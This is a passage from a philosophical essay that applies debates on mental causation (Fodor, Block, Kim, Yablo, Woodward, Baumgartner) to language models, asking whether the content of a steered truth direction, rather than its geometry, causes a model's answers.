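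The law about rivers also depends on a mechanism, the movement of water and sediment around a bend. Fodor thought psychology has laws of the same kind. For example, people who want something and believe an action will get it tend to take that action. He called such laws intentional, meaning that they refer to what mental states are about. The mechanism behind them is computation, which operates on form. On this view, content has its effects through the formal process, just as meandering has its effects through the movement of water.

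This account gives the right results for the soprano. There is a law connecting the pitch and loudness of a sound with the shattering of glass, but none connecting pleas to a lover with it. There may well be a rough law that people who understand a cry for help go and get help, and if so, the meaning of her words is causally responsible for the stagehand's running. The letter stamped on a tuning fork is a harder case, because forks stamped "A" reliably set the same glasses ringing. Fodor has to deny that this regularity is a law, presumably because it would fail if someone restamped the forks. So the account requires more than a good correlation between content and behavior.

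It also requires form and content to correspond, which is difficult if what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor's solution was narrow content, which physically identical thinkers share wherever they are. Jones and colleagues object that narrow content has no truth value until someone specifies the thinker's surroundings, so states that differ only in narrow content seem to fail Fodor's own requirement that attitudes be true or false.

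Fodor later gave up narrow content. On his new view, as Brook and Stainton (1997) explain in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, form and content only have to go together reliably, and only in worlds with laws like ours. Fodor compared this to a shopkeeper who accepts bills because of how they look and usually ends up with genuine ones, because the police suppress counterfeiting. Cases like that of Oedipus, who didn't know that two of his representations were of the same woman, are rare accidents that psychology can treat as exceptions.

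Brook and Stainton point out that Fodor never says what does the job of the police in the mind. The only candidate they can think of is natural selection. For a language model, the obvious candidate is training. Ravfogel and colleagues' small network learned to separate true statements from false ones when doing so helped it predict text. However, training rewards accurate predictions of what people write, so it will keep a model's states in line with the truth only to the extent that what they write is true.

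Even if Fodor is right about laws, it is unclear how much content explains. *Does Semantics Run the Psyche* raises the objection that information leads someone to act because it is new, important or relevant, and that its meaning would be the same if it were none of these. A passenger who already knows that the train is late won't change her plans when she hears it again. Fodor can put such facts under "other things being equal", or attribute them to the passenger's other beliefs and desires. Either way, the content of a single belief explains what she does only in combination with many other things.

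### Does form screen off content?

In *Can the mind change the world?*, Block (1990) raised a problem that would remain even if form and content matched perfectly. Figdor quotes his "Paradox of the Causal Efficacy of Content", three claims that all seem true but don't seem compatible: the content of a thought is causally relevant to behavior, this content is the meaning of an internal representation, and the system's internal processors are sensitive to the syntactic form of representations, not to their meanings.

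Semantic tracking doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose that two clocks keep perfect time and that one of them is connected to an alarm. The other clock predicts exactly when the alarm will ring, but has nothing to do with its ringing. Content might be like the unconnected clock. The technical way to express this is that form screens off content from behavior. If F is the form of a state, C its content and O an output, then

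P(O | F, C) = P(O | F)

For anyone who knows the form, learning the content doesn't change the probability of the output. This holds for any language model, since the activations and weights determine the probabilities of the next token. Learning the form can still change the probability for someone who already knows the content, because two vectors that both stand for truth can have different effects, for instance if one is longer.

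We can stop the unconnected clock and find that the alarm still rings. We may not be able to vary a vector's content separately from its form in this way, because the vector's role in the network may fix its content. If it does, the equation is true automatically. The equation would also be true of properties that plainly matter. For example, a complete description of the particles in a falling paperweight screens off the fact that it is square, yet the dent in the clay is square because the paperweight is. *Is There A Problem*, which cites Block's remarks on screening off, argues that most properties of any cause are irrelevant to its effect. To show that mental properties are among them, a skeptic needs what the paper calls the missing link, a further principle by which one causal explanation excludes another.

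Block also gave an example that challenges Fodor's appeal to laws. A doctor in a Molière play explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a property that puts people to sleep. Pills with a dormitive virtue do put people to sleep, other things being equal, so the dormitive virtue seems to figure in a law. But the pill's chemistry causes the sleep, and having a property that causes sleep isn't an additional cause. If a state counts as the belief that it snowed partly because it makes people expect late trains, then citing its content to explain why someone expects a late train may be no better than the doctor's explanation.

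Comparing content to a dormitive virtue is fair only if we define the content by the effect we want to explain. Someone who believes that it snowed on the mountain may pack boots, cancel a hike or tell a friend to drive slowly, depending on what else she believes and wants. The belief's content helps us predict effects we didn't rely on when we attributed the belief to her, whereas a dormitive virtue predicts only sleep.

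Figdor questions whether syntax is any more able than meaning to have effects. Being a noun or a conditional is an abstract property. A processor can respond to it only because the symbols that have it also have suitable physical properties, which in a brain might be patterns of neural activity. If this is enough for syntax to have effects, Figdor thinks it should be enough for meaning too, provided that meaning depends on physical structure in the right way. She argues that it might, even when meaning depends on a thinker's surroundings, because there is no good scientific reason to assume that neural structures never depend on those surroundings too. Similarly, the length and direction of a language model's vectors are already abstractions from the voltages in a chip, so anyone who says that the geometry caused the output has accepted that an abstract property can be causally relevant.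 Rescorla goes further in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012). He denies that digital computation is just formal manipulation of syntax, and uses an interventionist theory of causal relevance to defend a causal role for content.

### One gate, two functions

Harbecke and Shagrir argue that content is causally relevant, without denying that computation is insensitive to it. They rely on computational indeterminacy, the fact that a single physical state can realize more than one formalism. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf argue in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2021) that, except in special cases, a system's physical dynamics don't determine which function it computes.

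The standard example is an electronic gate with two inputs. Its output voltage is high if at least one input is high, and low if both are low. The logical function it computes depends on which voltage stands for 1.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high stands for 1 | If low stands for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
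| low, high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes OR if high voltage stands for 1, and AND if low voltage does. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, connects the gate to a robot arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. In one setup, high voltages represent pressure and the arm moves if there is pressure on either side. In the other, low voltages represent pressure and the arm moves only if there is pressure on both sides. We would explain the arm's movement by OR in the first setup and by AND in the second, although the gate is physically the same. According to Shagrir, the content of the voltages determines which function the gate computes.

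He had argued for the general claim in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001). A cognitive system may have several syntactic structures at once, and aspects of its content determine which one it computes with. If so, content can help determine which computation explains the behavior even though no step of a computation responds to content.

Frances Egan, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, thinks that once we have described how the gate behaves at each voltage, content has nothing further to determine in the example. How the gate responds to each voltage is a fact about its internal organization. The relevant facts outside the gate are causal facts about how the sensors affect the voltages it receives. These facts may make it natural to say that a voltage represents pressure, but Egan regards this description as a gloss.

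Egan seems to be right about what moves the arm. An engineer could change when the arm moves by changing the wiring, but not just by reinterpreting what the voltages represent. Shagrir better explains why the movement counts as a response to pressure on either side or to pressure on both, since the gate's voltages don't settle that. But this looks like a question about how to describe the behavior. Harbecke and Shagrir can conclude that content is causally relevant only if the choice of description affects what causes what, and Egan denies that it does.

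Their disagreement may be smaller than it looks. A voltage may represent pressure because of how it is connected to the sensors and the arm. If so, Egan's causal facts are what give the voltage its content, and changing the wiring changes both those facts and the content.

A truth direction has the same kind of indeterminacy. Someone could reverse the sign of a model's activations along v, adjust the weights that write to v and read from it, and get a network with the same outputs. The vector that used to correspond to true statements would now correspond to false ones. So v doesn't stand for truth on its own, any more than a high voltage stands for pressure on its own. If v stands for truth at all, it does so because of how the rest of the network connects it to statements and answers.

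### A test that steering could fail

These connections are also where semantic tracking can succeed or fail. Suppose a model reads a story containing "If it snowed on the mountain, the train is late", followed by "It snowed on the mountain". The story leaves open whether the speaker is reliable about the weather. Researchers add a truth direction at the end of the statement about snow, then ask about the train. If the steered state has the content that it snowed, the model should become more confident that the train is late. If the researchers change the conditional to "If it snowed on the mountain, the museum is closed", adding the same vector in the same place should affect the model's answer about the museum but not its answer about the train.

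The effects should also depend on the direction of the inference. Suppose that the conditional is true and that the three possibilities it leaves open are equally likely. The probability of snow is then 1/3 and the probability of a late train is 2/3. Learning that it snowed raises the probability of a late train to 1. Learning that the train is late raises the probability of snow only to 1/2, since the train may be late for another reason. Learning that the train is on time lowers the probability of snow to 0. We shouldn't expect a model to reproduce these numbers, but its answers should show the same asymmetry. If the vector just makes "TRUE" more likely after any statement, the model will affirm both statements, whichever one the researchers steer. If the vector changes only what the model asserts about the steered statement, its answer about the other statement won't change.

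Passing this test wouldn't answer Block's argument, which assumes that form and content correspond. But failing it would seriously weaken the claim that steering had given the model a belief, because the state would lack the effects that folk psychology attributes to that belief.

The test needs a fair standard, because everyday generalizations have exceptions and models sometimes miss obvious conclusions. One option is to compare the steered model with the same model, unsteered, after it has read that the weather service confirmed the snow. Suppose the unsteered model expects a late train 80 percent of the time after reading this, and 40 percent without a reliable report. Steering that raises the figure from 40 to 75 percent would have nearly as large an effect as ordinary evidence. If steering makes the model affirm that it snowed but leaves the figure at 40 percent, the model is more like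 Mrs. T, who could still say that McKinley was assassinated but not whether he was dead.

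## Does a complete explanation in terms of vectors leave content nothing to do?

Suppose a model passes the test about the snow and the train, so that steering changes its expectations roughly as much as ordinary evidence would. A skeptic can accept this and still hold that the content of the steered state didn't help cause the new answer, because the activations and weights were already enough to produce it. The argument from screening off couldn't establish this without a principle by which one causal explanation rules out another. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim supplied such a principle in his exclusion argument.

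### Kim's argument, run on a steered model

Kim aimed the argument at people who think that mental properties depend on physical properties without being identical to them. Applied to the steered model, it has four premises:

- Distinctness: having the content that it snowed is not the same property as having a certain geometry.
- Supervenience: the content of the model's states can't differ without some difference in its activations or weights.
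- Completeness: the activations at one layer, together with the weights, are sufficient for the activations at later layers and for the probabilities of the next token.
- No systematic overdetermination: effects don't regularly have two separate sufficient causes.

*Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (Block 2003) sets out the steps, which apply to the model as follows. Suppose that a state with the content that it snowed causes a later state with the content that the train is late, and does so because of its content. The later content supervenes on later activations, so the earlier content can bring it about only by bringing about those activations. But the earlier activations and the weights are already sufficient for the later activations. Since the earlier content is distinct from the earlier geometry, it would have to be an extra sufficient cause, which the last premise rules out. So the geometry,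 not the content, caused the later state.

For instance, suppose an activation of 3.1 represents snow, and the next layer computes max(0, 3.1 − 2) = 1.1, which represents a late train. The value 3.1 is sufficient to produce 1.1, so by Kim's reasoning the fact that it represents snow makes no causal contribution.

Completeness is harder to defend for people than for models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders often argue that physicists have never needed a distinctively mental cause to fill a gap in their explanations, and probably never will. Crane (1992), in *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*, objects that "physical" is either trivial here, meaning whatever has causes and effects, or refers to what physicists study, in which case the premise wrongly rules out biological causes. Neither complaint applies to a model, where the premise is about particular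 numbers. Researchers can read off every activation and repeat the calculation. (The numbers fix only the probabilities of the next token. A random number generator often makes the final choice, but content doesn't help with that either.)

The ban on overdetermination is much weaker. Its usual defense is that a brain process and an independent process in a soul could produce the same movement every time someone acted only by an intolerable coincidence. This is a good objection to souls, but it applies only to causes that are independent of each other. Two marksmen who fire at the same moment overdetermine a death because either shot would have killed without the other. If a model's content supervenes on its activations and weights, nobody can remove the content and leave them unchanged, so there is no coincidence to explain.

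In a 1991 passage quoted in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, Kim wrote that an event can have "at most one complete and independent causal explanation". This principle doesn't exclude content that depends on the vectors, because such content isn't independent of them. The passage then adds "or one fully sufficient cause", without mentioning independence. The exclusion argument requires this stronger claim, but the point about coincidence doesn't support it.

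Barry Loewer accepted the overdetermination as harmless. Kim replied that mental causation has to be productive, meaning that the cause must generate the effect, and that human agency would otherwise be lost. Russo answers that bodily movement doesn't work that way. The path from a mental event to a movement includes a step at which one event stops something that would have prevented the movement, and stopping a preventer doesn't generate anything. Similarly, the voltage on a transistor's gate in a chip lets current through, but the current comes from the power supply. If only generation counts as causation, it is doubtful that a truth direction causes anything.

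### What if content just is geometry?

Another reply is to deny that content is distinct from geometry. If having the content that it snowed is the same property as having a certain geometry, the two can't compete as causes, just as water can't compete with H₂O.

Identifying a content with a region of activation space is difficult because one content can have many vehicles. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers and one in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192. If both models can represent that it snowed, that content can't be identical to a region in either space. Kim faced the same problem with pain, which may involve different physical states in people and octopuses. He responded that there is no single property of pain, only pain-for-humans, pain-for-octopuses and so on. By analogy, the smaller model would have one snow-content and the larger model another. This preserves the identity, but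 the two models would then have no content in common, and generalizations about what anyone who believes that it snowed will expect would no longer be about one kind of state.

Some philosophers hold that this model's having this content now is the same thing as its having this geometry now, although the two types of property differ. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, critics then ask the same question as in the case of the soprano's voice, which is whether the instance has its effects as an instance of the mental type or of the physical type.

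Where content is identical to a geometrical property, the exclusion argument fails, and saying that geometry rather than content caused the answer is like saying that H₂O rather than water put out the fire. But content can't be identical to the vector alone, because a network with the opposite vector and matching weights gives the same outputs. Any geometrical property that could be the content has to include how the later layers process the vector.

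### Being 3.1 and being above 2

Stephen Yablo accepts that mental states are distinct from their physical counterparts, but denies that a more specific property always makes a less specific one causally irrelevant. In an example from his *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, a pigeon pecks at a crimson patch. The patch's being crimson was enough to make the pigeon peck, but nobody would conclude that its being red made no difference. Being red is part of being crimson, and Yablo thinks a mental state is part of its physical counterpart in the same sense.

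He then asks how much of a cause the effect required. In his sense, one candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first occurred without the second. Unlike the earlier definition of screening off, this one doesn't use probabilities. On his account, a cause must be proportional to its effect. This means that no part of the cause may screen off the whole, since the cause would then include more than the effect required. The cause must also screen off anything larger that contains it.

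Suppose that a model's answer to a yes-or-no question depends on one activation, a, with

P("yes") = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − 2))

and that the model always gives the more probable answer.

| Activation | P("yes") | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.38 | "no" |
| 2.4 | 0.60 | "yes" |
| 3.1 | 0.75 | "yes" |
| 5.0 | 0.95 | "yes" |

On one occasion the activation is 3.1 and the model answers "yes". It would have given the same answer at any other activation above 2, such as 2.4 or 5.0, so being above 2 screens off being 3.1. Being above 1 isn't enough, because at 1.5 the model answers "no". By Yablo's standard, the model answers "yes" because its activation is above 2, not because it is 3.1.

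This result depends on which effect we want to explain. If we ask why the probability of "yes" was 0.75 and not 0.60, only the exact activation explains it. Ying and colleagues studied an effect of this kind when they measured small changes in the log probabilities of answers. This explanation doesn't conflict with the coarser one, just as the paperweight's shape and mass explain different features of one dent. But proportionality therefore doesn't favor coarse properties in general.

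Yablo allows only a cause's own parts to disqualify it by screening it off. A stricter rule that let any other event do so would leave very few causes, because causes usually work through later events, which screen them off. In a steered model, the activations at layer 20 fix the next-token probabilities, however those activations came about, so they screen off an edit at layer 15. The stricter rule would therefore imply that the edit didn't change the answer. In making this objection, Yablo draws on Bertrand Russell, who used a similar argument against the whole notion of a cause.

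Counting only proportional properties as causes may also exclude too much. The activation's being 3.1 would then not be a cause of "yes" at all, which is hard to reconcile with the vector explanation being complete. *Contrastive mental causation* proposes that causes and effects always involve contrasts, which lets a mental property and its physical realizer both cause the same effect. In the example, the activation's being 3.1 rather than 1.5 made the model answer "yes" rather than "no", while its being 3.1 rather than 2.4 made no difference. *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation* also argues that Yablo's observations have less force than he thought and support a contrastive account. Such an account seems right for the example, and it removes any need to choose between the exact number and the threshold as the cause.

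### Is "above the threshold" a content?

So far the competition has been between two geometrical properties. With thousands of numbers in place of one, "above the threshold" becomes

v · h > t

where h is the activation, v is a direction and t is the threshold. The activations that satisfy this lie on one side of a flat boundary. Describing them takes a vector and a number, and no mention of what they represent. A vending machine that accepts any disc heavier than five grams likewise responds to a fairly coarse property of coins, but it doesn't respond to their being legal tender.

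Content can also be incorrect. Suppose steering pushes the activation for "The city of Chicago is in Canada" above the threshold. If being above the threshold means that the model takes the statement to be true, then the model has made a mistake. But the inequality v · h > t only describes where the activation is, not whether it is correct. To assign content to the region above the threshold, we need a reason to treat activations there as right for some statements and wrong for others.

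*Crimson brain, red mind* attacks the same step in Yablo's theory. The paper points out that different specific versions of one general property exclude each other. A patch can't be crimson and scarlet all over, and an activation can't be both 2.4 and 3.1. But the physical realizers of a mental property needn't exclude each other. For example, a model might have different vectors at two layers that both represent, at the same time, that it snowed. So the threshold example fits the red and crimson pattern well, but the relation between content and vectors may not.

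Another of Yablo's arguments bears more directly on content. In an example from W. V. Quine, a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get onto that roof. Many different brain states would count as wanting this, and Quine thought that no manageable anatomical description could cover all and only those states. They belong together because of their relation to the roof. Yablo adds that he gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris, however he thinks of the city. The content of the belief picks out what these occasions have in common, which a list of his internal states would not do.

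For a language model, this argument for content would work if the states that represent snow on the mountain were scattered around activation space with no simple boundary, yet all had the same effect on the model's expectations about the train. A good truth direction is evidence against such scattering, at least for truth. The better a linear probe separates a model's activations for true and false statements, the weaker the argument becomes, because one vector and one threshold then unify each group without reference to content.

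The case for content is stronger when we compare models. If two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions, no region of activation space contains both models' states, so something else must unite them. The skeptic will suggest a shared role, such as the same connections to inputs and outputs. On some theories of content, that role may be what content is, as long as we don't define it just by the answer we want to explain.

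### Programming for an effect

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit concede more to Kim. They distinguish causal efficacy, which belongs to the physical properties that produce an effect, from a weaker causal relevance that higher-level properties can have. They compare such properties to a computer program, which ensures that something of a certain kind will happen, although the machinery produces it. A higher-level property "programs for" an effect if its presence ensures that some lower-level property produces the effect.

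In the threshold example, being above 2 ensures that the activation has some exact value that yields "yes". Saying that it was above 2 also gives information that "3.1" leaves out, namely that 2.4 would also have yielded "yes". The content that it snowed could program for an expectation of a late train in the same way, if every state with that content also had a geometry that produced the expectation.

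Kim thought that program explanation makes higher-level properties informative about causes but leaves them epiphenomenal. That is a fair criticism if the aim was to show that content causes behavior in the same sense as geometry. Nor does a higher-level property cause an effect just because the effect stays the same when the realizer changes. Opium and a chemically different sleeping pill share a dormitive virtue, but that doesn't make the virtue a further cause of sleep. Program explanation therefore doesn't refute Kim, but it gives us a reason to keep mentioning content even if he is right.

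However, a skeptic who relies on Jackson and Pettit's distinction has to say which properties are efficacious, and it is doubtful that the exact activation is one of them. An activation value of 3.1 ensures only that the computer is in one of many physical states, and it is the physical state that moves the current.

### The hardware beneath the vectors

Computers store activations as strings of bits. An activation of about 3.1 is 0100001000110011 in float16, a common 16-bit format, and 0100000001000110 in bfloat16, another. The bits are patterns of charge or voltage, which vary from chip to chip. So activations relate to hardware much as contents are supposed to relate to activations. Being 3.1 isn't identical to any one pattern of voltages, but it supervenes on the physical state of the machine, and that physical state is sufficient for everything the machine does next. Kim's principle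 therefore applies to the geometry of activations as well, and if it shows that content does nothing, it shows that geometry does nothing either.

An explanation in terms of hardware is even more complete than one in terms of vectors, which is complete only as long as the hardware works correctly. If a stray particle flips a bit in memory, the output may change in a way that the physics of the chip predicts but the equations of the network don't.

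Philosophers have named physics, biology, neuroscience and the "syntactic" part of cognitive science as the complete explanation that threatens mental causation. Weslake (2024, *Exclusion Excluded*) thinks that each poses an equal threat, and that the higher-level explanations face the same threat from the lower-level ones. If exclusion removes mental causes, it also removes every other cause that doesn't appear in the most complete explanation.

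Block asks what happens if there is no such explanation, since physicists don't know whether matter has a bottom level. If every property depends on a lower one without end, Kim's principle implies that causal powers drain away and nothing causes anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that nobody can say whether cancer has ever killed anyone until physicists settle the question. No court should accept this argument, and Block concludes that the exclusion principle is false.

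A skeptic could accept part of the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some philosophers think the causal powers we attribute to biological and other higher-level properties are open to question. But a skeptic who applies this view to models has to give up both the claim that content caused the answer and the claim that geometry did.

One of Kim's replies to the drainage argument, which Block quotes from *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), is that Socrates' mental properties are on the same level as the physical properties they supervene on, because all of them are properties of Socrates. Causal powers therefore don't pass from Socrates down to his molecules. Block answers that the powers of Socrates' mental properties could still drain into his physical properties, whatever level we assign them to, and Kim granted that there was still a problem within a level. Similarly, a computer's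 activations and voltages can still compete as causes even though both are properties of one machine.

Kim's other reply is stronger. Some properties of a whole consist in its having certain parts arranged in a certain way, as being water consists in being made of H₂O. He called these micro-based properties and held that each is identical to the arrangement. If they are identical, they can't compete as causes, so the drainage stops there. He continued to defend a revised version of the exclusion argument against Block in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation* (2003).

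Being 3.1 can't be identical to an arrangement of charges, because many different arrangements can realize it. Block makes the same objection using rigidity. Diamond is crystalline and glass isn't, but while they stay rigid both obey the same laws of motion, and rigidity seems to cause the same things in each. Crane's example is temperature, which is the average kinetic energy of molecules in a gas but not in a plasma or in empty space. Kim's usual response is to split the property into, for example, rigidity-in-crystals and rigidity-in-glass. The same reasoning would split 3.1 into 3.1-in-float16 and 3.1-in-bfloat16, with further divisions for different chips. A truth direction would split in the same way if someone moved the model to another computer.

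This is a lot to accept, and accepting it wouldn't give geometry an advantage over content. If a skeptic can say that being 3.1 is identical to one arrangement of charges in one machine and a different arrangement in another, a defender of content can say that having the content "it snowed" is identical to one geometry in one model and a different geometry in another. Both identities also have to include how the rest of the system treats the state. Circuits designed for bfloat16 would treat the float16 bits for 3.1 as 44.75, so the bits stand for 3.1 only in a system that treats them as float16. Likewise, v stands for truth only because of how the rest of the model treats it.

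### Dropping the exclusion principle

Weslake recommends rejecting the principle. He works within interventionism, the theory that X causes Y if a suitable manipulation of X would change Y, but much of his reasoning doesn't depend on the details of that theory. Experimenters testing whether something is a cause hold rival causes fixed, which makes sense only for rivals that can vary independently of the cause being tested. Nobody can hold an activation at 3.1 while moving it below 2, and this is no evidence that being above 2 is irrelevant to the answer. Likewise, if the activations and weights determine what a state means, we can't change its content while holding them fixed, and this is no objection to the claim that content is a cause.

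This keeps what was plausible in Kim's argument. A soul's states could vary while the brain stayed the same, so they would compete with physical causes. If the physical causes are sufficient, changing the soul's states would make no difference to the effect. Weslake's reasoning therefore defends the causal role of properties that physical states necessitate, but not that of souls.

However, this defense protects content only if the model's internal state determines that content. Suppose content also depends on something outside that state, such as the model's history. Then we can change the content without changing the output by changing the history and keeping the weights and activations the same. We can also hold the history fixed and change the activations, which changes both the content and the output. Weslake shows that his theory counts content as a cause here, because the theory requires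 only one suitable set of conditions in which changing the content changes the output.

Weslake regards this as a weakness in the theory. The meaning of a pocket calculator's internal states depends partly on how people interpret them. If we hold the interpretation fixed and change the physical states, we change both the meaning and the number on the display, but Weslake doesn't think the meaning causes the calculator's output. Yet he doesn't want to rule out every case with this structure. The presence of air is a cause of a match lighting, even though changing the oxygen would matter and changing only the other gases wouldn't. Interventionists need to explain why minds are like the match and not like the calculator. A language model could plausibly be like either, since it is a computer program but acquired its internal states through training.

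So a skeptic who thinks that geometry causes a model's answers but content doesn't needs to identify a relevant difference between them. The obvious candidate is that content, unlike geometry, depends on the outside world. Crane rejects several other arguments against mental causation, but he considers this dependence a genuine problem because it is hard to see how his thought's being about Chicago could affect what he does in London. He proposes that thoughts have internal features that act as causal surrogates for their contents, and that we posit those features only because they stand in for contents. Whether or not this solution succeeds, the problem it addresses is separate from the exclusion problem. Vectors and weights fully determine a model's output, but that can't show that geometry causes the output and content doesn't, because the voltages fully determine it too, and the same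 argument would rule out geometry as a cause.

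## Can changing a vector count as changing a content?

Researchers who steer a model change a vector. Those who think content causes behavior claim that steering also changes what one of the model's states means, and that the model's answer changes for this reason. Interventionism, the theory behind Weslake's reply to Kim, seems suited to testing this claim because it explains causation in terms of what would happen if someone manipulated the cause. But only some manipulations count as tests of causation under interventionism, and it is unclear whether steering counts as one for content.

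### What counts as an intervention

The philosopher James Woodward developed the best-known version of the interventionist theory of causation. In *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, he calls X a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y, at least for some values of the other variables. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if an intervention on X would change Y while separate interventions hold all other variables in the set fixed.

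Something can be a direct cause of an outcome without being a total cause of it. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis. If the two effects cancel exactly, giving women the pill doesn't change how many get thrombosis, so the pill isn't a total cause. It is still a direct cause, because it makes thrombosis more common when experimenters hold pregnancy fixed. The effects of steering could cancel in the same way. A truth direction might make "TRUE" more likely through some later components and less likely through others, and an experiment that records only the answer measures the net effect.

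Not every way of changing X is an intervention on it. A drop in atmospheric pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and also brings a storm. Someone who lowered the reading by lowering the pressure would get a storm too, but barometers don't cause storms. Woodward therefore requires that an intervention on X affect Y only through X, and not by any other route. The full definition, which Baumgartner quotes in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, has four conditions. I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if:

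- I causes X.
- I acts as a switch for the other causes of X, so that they no longer affect it.
- Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
- I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that lies on a path that doesn't go through X.

Steering comes close to meeting these conditions if X is the vector. The edit changes one activation and affects the output only through that activation. But steering doesn't fully meet the second condition, because researchers add αv to the activation the prompt produced, so the new activation still depends partly on the prompt. Replacing the whole activation with one from another prompt, as Marks and Tegmark did to find out where to steer, meets that condition too.

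Now let X be the content of the steered state. If the edit changes the content, it does so by changing the vector, and the vector affects the output whether or not its content does anything. This looks like lowering the barometer by lowering the pressure. To do better, researchers would have to change the content while holding the vector fixed. If content supervenes on the vector and the weights, they can't. (They may be able to do the reverse and change the vector while keeping the content, if several vectors have the same content.)

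### An exclusion argument for interventionists

Baumgartner turned this difficulty into a general argument against higher-level causes. Let M be a mental property, P the physical property it supervenes on, and Q a physical effect of P. Supervenience isn't a causal relation, so the causal path from P to Q doesn't go through M. An intervention on M with respect to Q must therefore be independent of P. But M can't change without a change in P. So no intervention on M with respect to Q is possible, and by Woodward's definition M doesn't cause Q.

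This argument is in one way stronger than Kim's, because it doesn't need to rule out overdetermination. It also challenged the hope of philosophers such as Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober that interventionism would let experiments settle whether mental properties have physical effects. Like Kim's argument, it also counts against geometry as a cause, because activations supervene on voltages.

Baumgartner points out that leaving P out of the analysis and considering only M and Q doesn't remove the need to hold P fixed, because the fourth condition covers every cause of Q, including those an investigator leaves out. If we weakened the condition to cover only the variables under study, anyone who left out atmospheric pressure could conclude that barometers cause storms.

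### Woodward's amendment

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that arguments of this kind rest on a mistake about what to hold fixed. He changed the theory so that an intervention on M may also affect Q through the properties that M supervenes on, and experimenters testing M don't have to hold those properties fixed. They must still control for ordinary causes of Q.

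Two comparisons support the change. Total cholesterol is the sum of low-density cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol, which helps prevent it. Nobody would test whether total cholesterol matters by trying to change it while holding both kinds fixed, because the total can't change unless at least one of them does. Similarly, a researcher testing whether a drug cures a disease doesn't try to give patients the drug while holding its chemistry fixed, and doesn't conclude from this that the drug is useless.

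Under the amended theory, steering can be an intervention on content, but it isn't automatically a good one. The theory exempts only what the content supervenes on from being held fixed. If whether a model takes a statement to be true depends only on the activation's component along v, researchers still have to hold the other components fixed. Steering along a logistic regression direction fails to do this if the direction also lowers another component to correct for the formality of the wording.

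On the amendment, the letter on the tuning fork also has no effect on the glass. The letter doesn't supervene on the fork's pitch, so an experimenter still has to hold the pitch fixed while changing the letter.

### Does the amendment beg the question?

Baumgartner doubts that the comparisons carry over to mental properties. Total cholesterol is just a sum, and medical researchers assume that a drug works through its chemistry, so in both cases there is no second causal route to control for. But some philosophers hold that mental properties don't reduce to physical ones and have causal powers of their own. On their view there may be two routes to the effect, and letting P vary along with M could spoil the experiment just as letting the pressure vary does. These philosophers need to show that irreducible properties never confound results in this way, and the cholesterol example doesn't show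 that.

This objection is weaker against someone who thinks that a vector's content consists in its role in the network. She is in much the same position as the medical researcher, since she doesn't believe there is a second route. But her view also means she can't credit content with anything beyond what the network does.

Even the amended theory gives content little independence from its vector. If content at layer 15 affects the answer, then according to Baumgartner's analysis it must do so by directly affecting the vector's first physical effect, which here would be the activations at layer 16. From there on, the content and the vector influence the answer along the same path.

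Baumgartner also argues that no experiment could support the amendment. Two causal diagrams of a steered model could both have an arrow from the vector to the later activations, while only one has a further arrow from the content to the later activations. The epiphenomenalist prefers the diagram without the further arrow. The diagrams differ only in what would happen if someone changed the content while holding the vector fixed, which is impossible. Yet the amended theory always requires the diagram with the extra arrow when changing the content and vector together changes the output. If this means that epiphenomenal properties of this kind never exist, the theory assumes what the epiphenomenalist denies.

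Woodward answers that causal structures differ only if manipulations would have different results, so the two diagrams represent the same causal structure. Baumgartner replies that the extra arrow then reflects only a convention for drawing diagrams. A convention of drawing as few arrows as possible would favor the epiphenomenalist.

Baumgartner seems right that a successful steering experiment can't favor one diagram over the other. This is a problem for the skeptic too, because no steering experiment could show that the extra arrow is missing. But an experiment can show that a content fails even the amended test, if changing that content makes no difference to the output.

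The dispute continued after Woodward's reply. *Antireductionist Interventionism* (Stern and Eva 2020) responds to Alexander Gebharter, who revived the exclusion argument using causal Bayes nets, the diagrams that link causal arrows to probabilities. Gebharter's argument resembles the one about screening off.

### Rescorla's way out

Rescorla uses interventionism to test whether content affects computation. If computers only manipulated meaningless symbols, we could give a symbol a new meaning and the computation would run exactly as before, so content would fail the test.

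Rescorla rejects this picture of computation and holds that a theory can instead classify a machine's states by what they represent. A state that represents snow is then a different computational state from one that represents hail, and the theory doesn't have to mention a meaningless symbol that could represent either. Changing the content therefore means changing the machine's computational state. If the machine then does something different, by this test, content is a cause of its behavior.

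This can't be the whole answer for language models. They have activations, whether or not we call them syntax, and these would be an obvious thing to hold fixed. Rescorla's argument needs a reason not to hold them fixed, which Woodward's amendment was meant to provide. But Rescorla does remove one of the skeptic's advantages. If computation isn't formal by definition, the skeptic has to show that sorting a model's states by form explains its behavior better than sorting them by content, and whether it does is at least partly an empirical question.

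### Two contrasts

Taken literally, the amended theory also accepts too much, a problem unrelated to epiphenomenalism. Recall the model that answers "yes" whenever an activation is above 2. Whether the activation's last digit is odd or even supervenes on the activation. Changing the activation from 3.1 to 1.4 changes the last digit from odd to even and the answer from "yes" to "no". So manipulating this property can change the output, and under the theory we can't hold the activation fixed. But we shouldn't conclude that the answer depends on whether the digit is odd or even, because changing 3.1 to 3.2 also makes the last digit even and leaves the answer the same.

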